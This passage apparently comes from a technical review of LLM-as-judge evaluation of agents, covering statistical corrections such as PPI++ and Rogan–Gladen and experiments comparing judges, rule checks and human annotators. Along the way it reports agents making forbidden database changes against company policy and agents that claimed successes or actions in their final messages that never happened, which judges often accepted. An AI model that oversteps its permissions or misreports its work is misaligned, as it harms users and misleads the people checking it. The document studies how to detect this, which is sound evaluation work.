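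For graded scores, a single weight may not be enough. A straight line fits badly if a judge's 1 and 2 correspond to similar human scores but a 3 corresponds to a much higher one. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, PPI and PPI++ remained valid in this situation, but estimating the average human score separately for each judge score gave narrower intervals.

### How many labels a judge can save

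The gain from PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The calibration set is worth

m / (1 − ρ² × n / (n + m))

human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.34, which gives 146. If the judge scored a million runs instead of 1,000, the result would rise only to 153. Once there are many more judge scores than labels, additional ones hardly help, because the uncertainty that remains is about how the judge errs.

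Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can beat this, provided that people label a uniformly random sample and the method uses only the pass-or-fail scores. They then ask how large ρ² can be when the system under evaluation is at least as capable as the judge. Their theorem applies when

0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ θ

where agreement is the raw agreement between the judge and the human labels. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels, however many runs it scores. This is the origin of the paper's subtitle, *LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data*.

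If agreement is no higher than the pass rate, the judge makes at least as many errors as there are bad runs. Each bad run that it passes is one of those errors, so it must wrongly fail at least as many good runs as the number of bad runs it correctly fails. A run that the judge fails is therefore at least as likely to be good as bad. The same is true of a run that it passes, because the judge errs on at most half of all runs and at least half of all runs are good.

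If a run has a chance r of being bad, the variance of its label is r(1 − r), which is at least r/2 when r is at most one half. Averaging this bound over the runs that the judge passes and those it fails shows that the variance remaining after the verdict is at least half the overall share of bad runs. The variance before the verdict is the share of bad runs times the share of good runs, which is less than the share of bad runs. The verdict therefore removes at most half of the variance.

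Agreement can be misleadingly high under this condition. Suppose an agent passes 90% of its runs. A judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time and adds no information. The best possible judge with 90% agreement would catch all 100 bad runs in every 1,000 but also fail 100 good ones, and it would make each human label as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passed a random 90% of runs would agree with people 82% of the time and report the right pass rate on average, but would also save no labels.

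High agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking of agents either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one agent's pass rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. Without further assumptions, the ranking is certain to be correct only when the gap exceeds 20 points. To rank two agents that differ by 2 points, a team relying on raw judge scores would need more than 99% agreement on each.

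Many agent evaluations fall outside the theorem's condition. In the example, agreement is 77.5% and the pass rate is 50%, so the theorem sets no limit, but the judge still helps much less than doubling the number of labels would. The theorem doesn't apply to the *CXBench* counts either, because the expert and judge agreed on 88% of runs and the expert passed only 22.5%. The squared correlation in those counts is 0.48, so the judge could make each label worth at most 1.9 labels. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity could raise that to 2.8 at a pass rate of 50%.

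Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest that gains above two are rare. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the best possible gain stayed below two even when a stronger model judged a somewhat weaker one. It exceeded two when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a pass or fail increased the gain, bringing it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than its judge.

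These were mostly tasks on which judging is about as hard as answering. Checking an agent's work may be much easier than doing it, for example when the judge has a detailed rubric and the final database. Dorner and colleagues accept that savings can then be larger, and show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system under evaluation.

With unlimited judge scores and a random calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above the same threshold, 0.5. At a 50% pass rate, a judge that is equally good at recognizing good and bad runs needs sensitivity and specificity above 85%. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons and found none accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

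### Reusing human labels for a new agent

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it can stay accurate when the pass rate changes. Suppose the 100 labels come from an older agent that passed 80% of its runs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both agents. On the older agent's runs, the judge's false passes and false fails offset each other enough that it overstates the pass rate by only 4 points. PPI would subtract those 4 points from the new agent's 67.5% and give 63.5%, while PPI++ would give about 70%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the older agent's labels.

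The advantage disappears if the error rates change. Suppose the new agent also passes 50% of its runs but describes its failures more persuasively, so that the judge's specificity falls from 60% to 50%. The judge now passes 72.5% of runs. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.725 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.55 = 59%. The judge's score has risen by 5 points and the corrected estimate by 9, although the true pass rate is unchanged.

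*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that dividing by J amplifies any such mismatch. Switching to PPI++ while keeping the old labels does not avoid this problem. PPI++ is unbiased on another agent only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In the example, λ would have to rise from 0.57 to 1.8.

Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, scored Gemma 3 lower by 12.7 and 11.5 points. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one calibration set for both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

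Separate calibration labels for each model removed the confident error, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then about 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels put the right model ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true difference. The judges were poor at grading Gemma 3's answers, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

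Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a correction. Passing this check does not prove that sharing labels is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Qwen confidently ahead by 5.7 and 8.9 points when the two models were almost exactly level.

Agent runs show the same instability. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested fixed judges on three agent datasets. Correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on an earlier agent sometimes made the estimate worse. In eight comparisons on SWE-bench, where agents fix software, the judges' scores alone showed a significant improvement, but the reference labels were inconclusive. On τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers, a judge confidently favored the worse of two agents.

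*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only if the calibration set covers the kind of runs under evaluation and the judge is informative. Otherwise, the evaluator should report a set of possible values. In the example, if the judge's specificity on a new agent is between 50% and 70%, a reported rate of 67.5% is compatible with a true rate between 39% and 58%. The next step is to test the protocol on real agent evaluations with live judges.

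The safest way to evaluate a new agent is to label a fresh random sample of its runs and use PPI++. A team can't tell whether the judge's error rates have changed without labeling some of the new agent's runs, so reusing old labels is risky even when new versions appear often.

### Which runs to label, and how many

Since most of the uncertainty in the Rogan–Gladen example came from specificity, labeling more bad runs would help. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive method. The team first labels a pilot sample, for example ten good and ten bad runs, to estimate the judge's two error rates. It then aims for this ratio:

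bad runs / good runs = (1/p − 1) × √(false-pass rate / false-fail rate)

In the example, the ratio is 0.48 × √(0.40 / 0.05) = 1.36, so the team would label about 58 bad runs and 42 good ones. The standard error falls only from 7.4 to 7.1 points, partly because the rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero.

In practice, nobody knows which runs are bad until people label them. Picking only runs the judge marked as failures would leave out its false passes and distort the estimate of its specificity. The method is therefore most useful to a team that already has labeled runs. PPI and PPI++ assume that the labeled runs are representative, so they cannot use a deliberately unbalanced sample without reweighting it.

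*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the values of θ and the judge's two error rates that best explain all the data, but restricts each error rate to a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. The range is calculated from the calibration set and narrows with more labels. For example, if a judge correctly fails 30 of 50 bad runs, the estimate of its specificity must lie between about 52% and 67%.

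In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, if the bounds exclude the true error rates, the estimate can be biased, and collecting more data does not remove that bias. When bad outputs are rare, wrong bounds on the false-fail rate harm the estimate most. Shen and colleagues also use the same labels both to set the bounds and to fit the estimate. This works well in their tests, but their mathematical analysis does not cover it.

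*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the most practical guidance and introduces evalstats, a free software package that applies PPI++ to small evaluations. The package does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each agent or condition. The minimum of 15 is based partly on simulations and partly on earlier evidence that PPI performs poorly with very few labels.

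With these minimum numbers of labels, the error bars are reliable but still wide. In the worked example, the standard error of PPI++ would be about 10.5 points with 15 labels and 7.4 with 30. Even with 30, a 95% interval would span about 29 points, which might be enough to reject a very poor agent but not to choose between two similar ones.

Arawjo also gives thresholds for the judge. A judge is worthwhile if its squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a κ of roughly 0.6), which increases the value of the labels by about half. If the squared correlation is below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing, and the team should use the human labels alone or improve the judge. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, with a squared correlation of 0.34 and a κ of 0.55.

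Judge scores need correction even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail scores, an evaluator using a judge with a κ of 0.81 could find a difference between two equally good systems 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For ratings from 1 to 5, false findings were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a small systematic bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random error, so the bias produces a statistically significant difference between the systems.

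One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses artificial data about a tool that gives feedback on practice job interviews. A new version writes more plainly and briefly, but the judge favors long answers. On 60 sessions, the judge's raw scores showed no real difference between the versions (−0.08 points out of 25). With human labels for 15 sessions, the corrected difference was 1.43 points in favor of the new version, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The user did not need to know that length caused the bias to correct for it. The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so an agreement check would not have revealed the problem.

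The correction works only if the team randomly chooses which runs to label. If it compares two agents on the same tasks, people must label both agents' runs on each chosen task. The team must also not adjust the judge's prompt after looking at these labels. A judge tuned on them makes fewer errors there than on other runs, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of labels for tuning. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem, because PPI then treats the judge as faultless. Arawjo suggests adding one invented false pass and one invented false fail for each condition, and disclosing this in the results.

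### When human labels are wrong or disputed

All these methods treat the human label as the target. Lee and colleagues assume that raters do not disagree, or that the team has a rule for settling disagreements. If the raters in the worked example passed every good run but also 10% of the bad ones, each correction would converge on 55% instead of 50%. More labels from the same raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

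Pooling several ratings may not solve this. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how agents handle private information, compared the majority label of online crowdworkers with the authors' careful labels on 60 responses. Agreement (κ) was 0.62 on whether a response leaked information and 0.39 on omissions. If the careful labels are the target, the crowd majority is another imperfect judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to crowdworkers, so a crowd that is less accurate than the system under evaluation is a poor substitute for experts.

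The Dawid–Skene model, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists among the foundations of its approach, uses several people's ratings to estimate the true labels and each rater's error rates together. It can begin with majority labels, measure how often each rater disagrees with them, re-estimate the labels with more weight on the more accurate raters, and repeat until the labels stop changing. This helps when raters are careless or unequally skilled. But the model assumes that each item has one true label, so it would assign high error rates to a minority of physicians who hold a legitimate view.

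When more than one rating is reasonable, the team has to define θ differently. One option is the average share of qualified raters who would pass a run, so a run that six of ten would pass counts as 0.6. PPI can estimate this average even with one rating per run if the team picks both the runs and the raters at random. However, if raters must choose between pass and fail, the result measures the share who choose pass, which can differ from the share who find a pass reasonable.

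Estimates also depend on who the raters are, so ratings from ten specialists may not describe what general practitioners would accept. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses cases where the sampled raters and outputs differ from those in actual use. Its method prompts a judge to answer as people with particular characteristics and combines these artificial ratings with real ones. It can adjust for known differences between the sampled raters and those in actual use.

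### Several runs of the same task

The standard formulas also assume that runs are independent. Repeated runs of one task usually violate this, because an agent that fails a difficult booking once will probably fail it again. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured an intra-task correlation of 0.80 in one collection of runs. The correlation is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if runs of the same task always have the same result.

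If a team labels k runs of each task and the intra-task correlation is r, the variance of the human pass rate is larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

Suppose the 100 labels in the worked example cover five runs of each of 20 tasks. With r = 0.80, the factor is 4.2, so the 100 labels contain as much information as 24 independent ones. The standard error from human labels alone is 10.2 points instead of 5.0. Software that treats the labels as independent would give 5.0, and its 95% interval would miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time.

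Labeling one run from each of 100 tasks would bring the standard error back to 5.0 points with the same number of labels. Clustering also reduces the information in the judge's verdicts. If its 1,000 runs are five runs on each of 200 other tasks, and its verdicts are equally correlated, they carry as much information as about 238 independent verdicts. With PPI++, they are then equivalent to 32 additional human labels instead of 46.

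If the labels already exist, the team can calculate one result per task and treat the tasks as the units of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this with prompts. One set of its measurements had 195 rows from only 75 distinct prompts, so counting every row would have overstated the evidence. The team can also use a cluster-robust standard error, which allows for correlation within each group. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses one to account for similarities between judges from the same vendor, and widens its intervals because it has only eight vendors. An evaluation with 20 tasks would need a similar adjustment.

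These remedies can leave little to report. *Certified Selective Automation* tried to guarantee what share of human evaluation a judge could safely take over. Methods that assumed independent runs were not valid on clustered data, and the textbook adjustments, including keeping only one run per task, guaranteed almost nothing with a realistic number of tasks. More runs of the same tasks would not have helped much, because there were too few tasks. The available software is also limited, since evalstats cannot yet combine its judge correction with repeated runs. Its users must first reduce each task to a single run or score.

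## Experiments on agent runs: what rule checks and judges miss

A team needs to know how often a judge passes bad runs and fails good ones before it can correct the judge's scores or decide whether to use the judge. Several experiments measure these error rates by having rule checks, judges and people score the same agent runs. Judges mostly err by passing bad runs, while rule checks mostly err by failing good ones, but a different model or prompt can reverse a judge's bias.

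### Four evaluators on the same customer-service runs

The airline agent that cancelled a booking against policy was part of an experiment in which Im scored every run in four ways. Im took 50 airline tasks and 40 shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted each task three times under each of four conditions, one without safeguards and three with added checks meant to stop improper database changes. This produced 90 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 runs.

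| Evaluator | What it reads | What it takes from the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Database check | Final database and the agent's actions | Correct final database and required actions |
| Write check | Whether the agent changed the database | Whether the task called for a change |
| Judge | Transcript with tool calls | Nothing |
| Judge with policy | Transcript with tool calls, and the company's policy | Nothing |
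| Human annotators | Transcript, tool calls, database changes and policy | Nothing |

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, matched the database check on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database check failed, and it failed only 17 runs that the check passed.

To find out which evaluator was right, two annotators labeled 120 of the runs on three questions. Did the agent correctly handle a legitimate request, or properly refuse an illegitimate one? Did it comply with the policy? Did it change the database when it should have, and only then? The annotators saw neither the answer key nor any evaluator's verdict. They disagreed about at least one question on 62 runs and resolved these disagreements at a meeting.

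On the first question, task correctness, the judge's verdict matched the human label on an estimated 58% of runs, and the database check's verdict matched it on 82%. An evaluator that passed every run would have matched it on 57%.

Im then gave the 120 full transcripts to larger models from the same company. The paper reports false passes and false fails as shares of all runs. The next table converts them into sensitivity and specificity on task correctness. The last two columns are counts. A run is fully correct if the annotators approved it on all three questions.

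| Evaluator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 80% | 84% | 0 | 9 |
| Write check | 97% | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 11% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 100% | 11% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 23% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 92% | 21% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 70% | 6 | 11 |
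| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 26% | 100% | 0 | 40 |

GPT-4.1 mini catches about one bad run in nine. Its Youden's J is 0.09, so a Rogan–Gladen correction would multiply any sampling error by about 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, is far better, but it still passes more than half of the forbidden changes. Its J is 0.46, about the same as that of the write check, which calls no model, but the two make different mistakes.

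Giving the judges the policy barely affected the smaller models. With the policy, Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked 40 of the 55 fully correct runs as failures. Some of this strictness may come from Sol applying a different standard from the annotators, who had agreed to call a run compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had broken a rule earlier and then corrected it. A judge that reads the whole policy might fail such a run for the earlier breach. The agreement figures do not distinguish this difference in standards from ordinary judging errors.

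Policy compliance was also the question people agreed on least (κ = 0.306). An evaluator that called every run compliant would have matched the final labels on 69% of runs. None of the four original evaluators did better, and Sol with the policy matched the labels on 46%. The labels are too uncertain to be used to rank evaluators on compliance.

The write check detects changes that the task did not call for. The 11 forbidden changes are all of this kind, in runs where people also judged the decision wrong, so it is not surprising that the check caught all of them. Its record on all 53 wrong decisions about changing the database is more informative. It caught 24, while the database check caught 40 and Sol without the policy caught 34. In 25 of the 29 that the write check missed, the task did call for a change, but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

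The check also uses one item from the answer key. Im suggests a company could instead specify, for each type of request, whether a change should follow. That would work for a request to see an order's status, which should never change anything. But whether an agent should cancel a booking depends on the fare and the circumstances, so somebody would still have to work out the right answer case by case for the riskiest requests.

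The two annotators were Im and a colleague. All the judges came from one company, and there were only 11 forbidden changes. But the main result does not depend on how the annotators settled their disagreements. Counting only the labels they had agreed on independently leaves 10 forbidden changes, and GPT-4.1 mini passed all 10 with and without the policy.

### When rule checks reject valid work

The database check in that experiment wrongly failed more runs than it wrongly passed (11% against 7% of all runs). This tendency is much stronger on the web, where an agent can phrase an answer or reach a page in many ways. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers labeled each run for success, side effects and pointless repetition. The paper compares their labels with the benchmarks' own rule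 checks and with 12 judges.

It reports precision, the share of the runs an evaluator passes that experts also pass, and recall, another name for sensitivity. The rule checks had a precision of 83.8% but a sensitivity of 55.9%, so they failed 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, had a sensitivity of 83.1% but a precision of 69.8%, so experts judged about three in ten of the runs it passed to be failures.

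One task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule check failed it because the answer key accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park". Rule checks vary widely in quality. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, experts judged every run that passed the rule checks to be a success. On AssistantBench, where agents search the open web, they judged only a quarter of the passing runs to be successes.

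These errors affect some agents more than others. The next table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of shopping, forum and software sites.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Compared with the expert scores, the rule checks score Claude 24 points too low but Qwen only 4 points too low, while the judge scores Qwen 19 points too high and Llama 5 points too high. As a result, both methods rank Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put it 9 points below. The percentages for these two agents are consistent with 78 runs each, which would make Qwen's lead only two or three runs under each method, but the differences in error between agents are much larger than that. Two automated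 scores can therefore agree on a ranking and both be wrong, even when one usually scores too low and the other too high.

Lù and colleagues also read runs that the judge had scored wrongly. In several, the judge had accepted the agent's own account of what it did. One agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the product in the second row and second column. Another wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not. A third, asked to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box, put the right one in the cart and stopped, but the judge described a purchase that never took place.

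The expert labels are fairly reliable for the runs that two people labeled. The two labels matched on 89.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, which would be a κ of about 0.78 if both experts passed 42% of those runs. Most of the other runs have only one expert's label.

### Lenient and strict judges

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had six agents attempt 300 tasks on 136 live websites, where a fixed answer key soon goes out of date. At least two people labeled each run, and a third resolved any conflict. The researchers also built a judge, WebJudge, which agreed with the human labels on 83.6% of runs using GPT-4o and 85.7% using o4-mini, a reasoning model.

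The two versions have similar agreement but opposite biases. With GPT-4o, WebJudge overstated the success rate of all six agents, by 7.8 points on average. With o4-mini, it understated all six, by 3.8 points.

When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge on the runs from *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, the o4-mini version's bias grew. Its precision was 82.0%, close to that of the rule checks, but it had become so strict that it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 33.3% on WebArena instead of the experts' 55.1%. Its success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, slightly more than those of the rule checks. The GPT-4o version had a precision of only 73.7%, but its success rates were off by 5.9 points on average. Guerdan and colleagues' distinction between filtering and estimating a rate therefore matters for agent runs too. A team would prefer the o4-mini version for selecting good runs as training data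 and the GPT-4o version for estimating how often its agent succeeds.

Changing a judge's prompt can shift its bias as much as changing the model. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges on 272 runs in which agents operated desktop software such as spreadsheets and image editors. Annotators marked 139 runs as successes and 133 as failures. With a prompt that asked only whether the agent had completed the task, GLM-4.5V had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 71%. A second prompt also asked the judge to identify redundant steps, the first error and better actions. Sensitivity fell to 77% and specificity rose to 83%, probably because a judge that has just listed an agent's minor faults is more likely to mark the run as a failure.

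The stricter prompt gave the best precision of any single judge, 82.9%. This figure, from desktop runs, is not comparable with the 69.8% on web runs, because precision depends on the share of runs that succeed. About half of the desktop runs succeeded. If only a quarter had, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of 61%.

*CUARewardBench* also combines three verdicts, two from GLM-4.5V with the two prompts and one from another model, and accepts a result only when all three agree. The published rates imply that the three agreed on 178 of the 272 runs and were right on 163 of those, or 92%. A team could send the other 94 runs to people, but it would also need to sample the unanimous verdicts to have a chance of catching the nine or so bad runs that all three judges passed. The 92% is probably optimistic, since the researchers designed the combination after analyzing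 these same runs.

### What a judge must be shown

WebJudge was partly a response to two earlier designs. One showed the judge the agent's actions and only the last screenshot, which might show a list of hotels but not whether the agent had set the price filter. With GPT-4o as the model, this design agreed with people on 79.4% of runs. The other showed the judge every screenshot and the agent's final message, and with the same model it agreed with people on only 73.9%. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the final messages, in which agents often claimed successes they had not achieved, and to the number of images, which could exceed 100 in one run.

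WebJudge instead works in three steps:

1. It lists the requirements in the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions, but not the agent's final message.

Its agreement with people held up on runs of up to 80 steps, while the two earlier designs agreed with people much less as runs got longer.

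The most systematic test of a judge's inputs used mostly text answers instead of agent runs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges on seven public datasets and changed only the information each judge was given. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that its retrieved passages did not give a cost. A judge given only this careful answer flagged no error in three attempts. When also given the passages, one of which included a price range, it flagged the error.

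On a dataset of claims that people had checked against source texts, the three judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 0.57 to 0.59 without the source to 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Kumar and colleagues also found that the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to catch 98% of the errors found with the full text, while hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

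Showing the judge a correct example answer helped on questions with only one answer. When many summaries of a news article would be acceptable, however, showing the judge one good summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. The judge presumably treated the example as the only answer key and counted differences from it as errors. Stating the requirements explicitly reduced false complaints the most.

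This last result seems to conflict with Sol's behavior when it received the airline's policy. But a policy document covers every possible booking, so the judge must work out which clauses apply and whether the facts satisfy them, as well as use the kind of requirements that a list for one answer already provides. Giving the judge the relevant clause and record together might therefore help, although nobody tested this on Im's runs.

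Missing evidence can also make a judge too strict. In two of Im's safeguards, GPT-4.1 mini read the policy and a digest of the conversation before each database change. If it objected, the agent had to revise its request, and in the strictest condition repeated objections stopped the change. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of runs without safeguards, and the safeguards did not significantly reduce them.

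In one retail run, this model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because nothing it was shown confirmed that the order was still pending. The database had returned the order's status at character 950 of a 1,304-character result, but the digest kept only the first 800 characters. That limit truncated 59% of the shop's tool results. Im later found the same kind of fault in the material prepared for the human annotators and fixed it before they began.

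Longer excerpts do not always help, however. The judge that scored finished runs also saw shortened transcripts at first. Giving it the full text changed its agreement with people by at most 2 points, and it still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes.

Feedback from a judge that lacks the material it needs can be worse than no feedback. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model revised its answers in response to a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of instructions satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers only told the model to revise, the share rose to 87%.

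A judge that is itself an agent, like those surveyed by You and colleagues, can search for evidence that an evaluator did not supply. It might break the task into requirements, choose a tool to test each one, read the result, and continue until it can decide. For the cancelled booking, it could look up the fare in the reservation system, find the matching clause in the policy, and check whether any exception applied. WebJudge does only part of this because it selects from existing screenshots and cannot open a page to see whether an order went through.

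A judge that fetches evidence should help most where the transcript and the outcome differ, but it can also fail in new ways. It might query the wrong record, read a database that has changed since the run ended, or omit a decisive fact from its summary, as the digest did. It would also need read-only access so that it cannot alter what it is checking. None of these experiments compared such a judge with an ordinary one on the same runs, so its advantage on open-ended work is plausible but unmeasured here.

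### Why some validation studies report high agreement

Two recent benchmarks report much better agreement between judges and people. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents on requests that leave out details, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agent must infer the restaurant from the user's past activity and ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Sonnet 5 judges each run against about five criteria. On 100 runs, it agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria (κ = 0.89) and on 97.0% of the verdicts on whether the whole task succeeded (κ = 0.94).

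The judge's task is unusually easy because it receives the user's profile and the intended values, including the restaurant, time and number of guests. It only has to check the screenshots to see whether the agent entered them. This is close to grading against an answer key, but more flexible than the rigid matching that failed the Acadia answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge could decide, without a key, whether advice was sound.

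The agreement on whole tasks is partly due to how the criteria combine into a verdict. If disagreements on the criteria were independent, the judge and the annotator would agree on all five criteria in only about 80% of runs. But a run fails if it misses any one criterion, and the seven agents in the benchmark failed 52% to 74% of the tasks. When a run clearly misses two criteria, a disagreement about a third does not change the verdict.

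Each run also had only one annotator, so the agreement between annotators is unknown. With 100 runs, sampling error alone makes the 97% compatible with a true rate between about 92% and 99%.

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores office, legal, travel and other agents on their results and on how they work. To score how they work, Claude Opus 4.8 grades every step on goal alignment, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. Three annotators graded 50 steps from 25 tasks on the same four qualities. Claude's agreement with their average scores (κ = 0.851) was close to the annotators' agreement with one another (κ = 0.874).

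The annotators used the same detailed rubrics as the judge, after a practice session to align their interpretations. In one rubric, for a task about reconciling sales records, an agent earns the top range for efficiency if it reads all three files in a single call. People and judges can easily agree on whether it did, but their agreement doesn't show that this is a good measure of efficiency, or that the four qualities are the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote most of the rubrics, after human experts had written 40 examples, so the judge was applying criteria it had helped to define.

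The step-by-step scores correlate with task success at 0.47, which is some evidence that they capture something useful. But the human study covered only the judge of the agent's steps, not the separate grader that scores the result. When four models graded the same runs with the same rubrics, their scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with one another, so the choice of judge still makes some difference.

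These are sensible ways to build a benchmark. Narrow criteria and known intended values probably improve a judge's accuracy more than a stronger model does. But a κ of 0.85 or 0.89 from such a study isn't evidence about a broader question. Im's two annotators, who had a written guide but had to judge whole runs, reached a κ of 0.69 on task correctness and 0.48 on whether the agent was right to change the database. When human agreement is as low as 0.48, no study could show that a judge agrees with people at 0.89.

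### Unwanted behavior and cases that the experiments leave out

Safety teams use judges to search transcripts for harmful or unauthorized actions, which can occur even in successful runs. Examples include the forbidden database changes and the side effects in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, such as buying several products when the user asked for one. Lù and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini could detect these side effects, using four combinations of inputs. With each combination, experts found side effects in only about 7% of the runs it flagged (its precision). It detected between 32% and 76% of the runs that had side effects, depending on the inputs.

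Low precision is common when the behavior is rare, and a team can tolerate it if people review every flagged run. Missed cases are harder to handle, because a team finds them only by also reading runs that the judge did not flag. The model is small and old, so readers should not apply these rates to current judges, but a validation of any such judge needs to report both its precision and the share of cases it misses.

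Some failures cannot be detected from the record of a run. One task in *CUARewardBench* asks an agent to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot shows the size of the saved file. The judge got this run wrong, and a person with only the screenshots would also have to guess. A rule check that reads the file size would show whether the agent succeeded. In the other 52 errors that the researchers classified, the evidence was available, but the judge misread an image or an action, lacked knowledge of the software, or drew the wrong conclusion from facts it had interpreted correctly.

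The experiments also exclude many of the cases where teams most need judges. Xue and colleagues removed tasks with more than one possible interpretation. Ning and colleagues revised the user's history when it did not support one clear preference. Im and Lù and colleagues had annotators discuss disputed runs until they agreed on a single label. These steps make errors easier to count, because a pass can be counted as false only if the run really was bad, but they also remove rating indeterminacy from the data. The measured biases therefore apply to tasks such as booking, buying and editing, where people can eventually agree on what happened, and may not apply to advice or interpretation.

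## Rating studies: do judges track experts as well as experts track one another?

Teams often justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. The claim dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues reported that strong judges agreed with people on chatbot answers, including those in MT-Bench, more than 80% of the time, the same level as agreement between people. Researchers still borrow their figures. *MindTailor* (2026), which describes a system for emotional support, uses Zheng and colleagues' human agreement (about 81% without ties and 63% with them) as the baseline for its own judges. But people may agree more or less about emotional support than about chatbot answers, so the baseline has to come from the same task.

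### Experts who disagree but rank models consistently

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 413 decisions of the kind European executives face. Forty-seven experts wrote the tasks, drawing on cases from their own work in finance, marketing, business and product management. In one task, the head of a German grocery chain wants a memo recommending one of three plans, two of them for expanding into Italy. The models had no tools or files, so the study covers single written answers rather than agent runs, although an agent might well end a run with such a memo.

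Two experts graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They used three instruments:

- a rubric with five qualities, such as reasoning and actionability, each scored from 1 to 5
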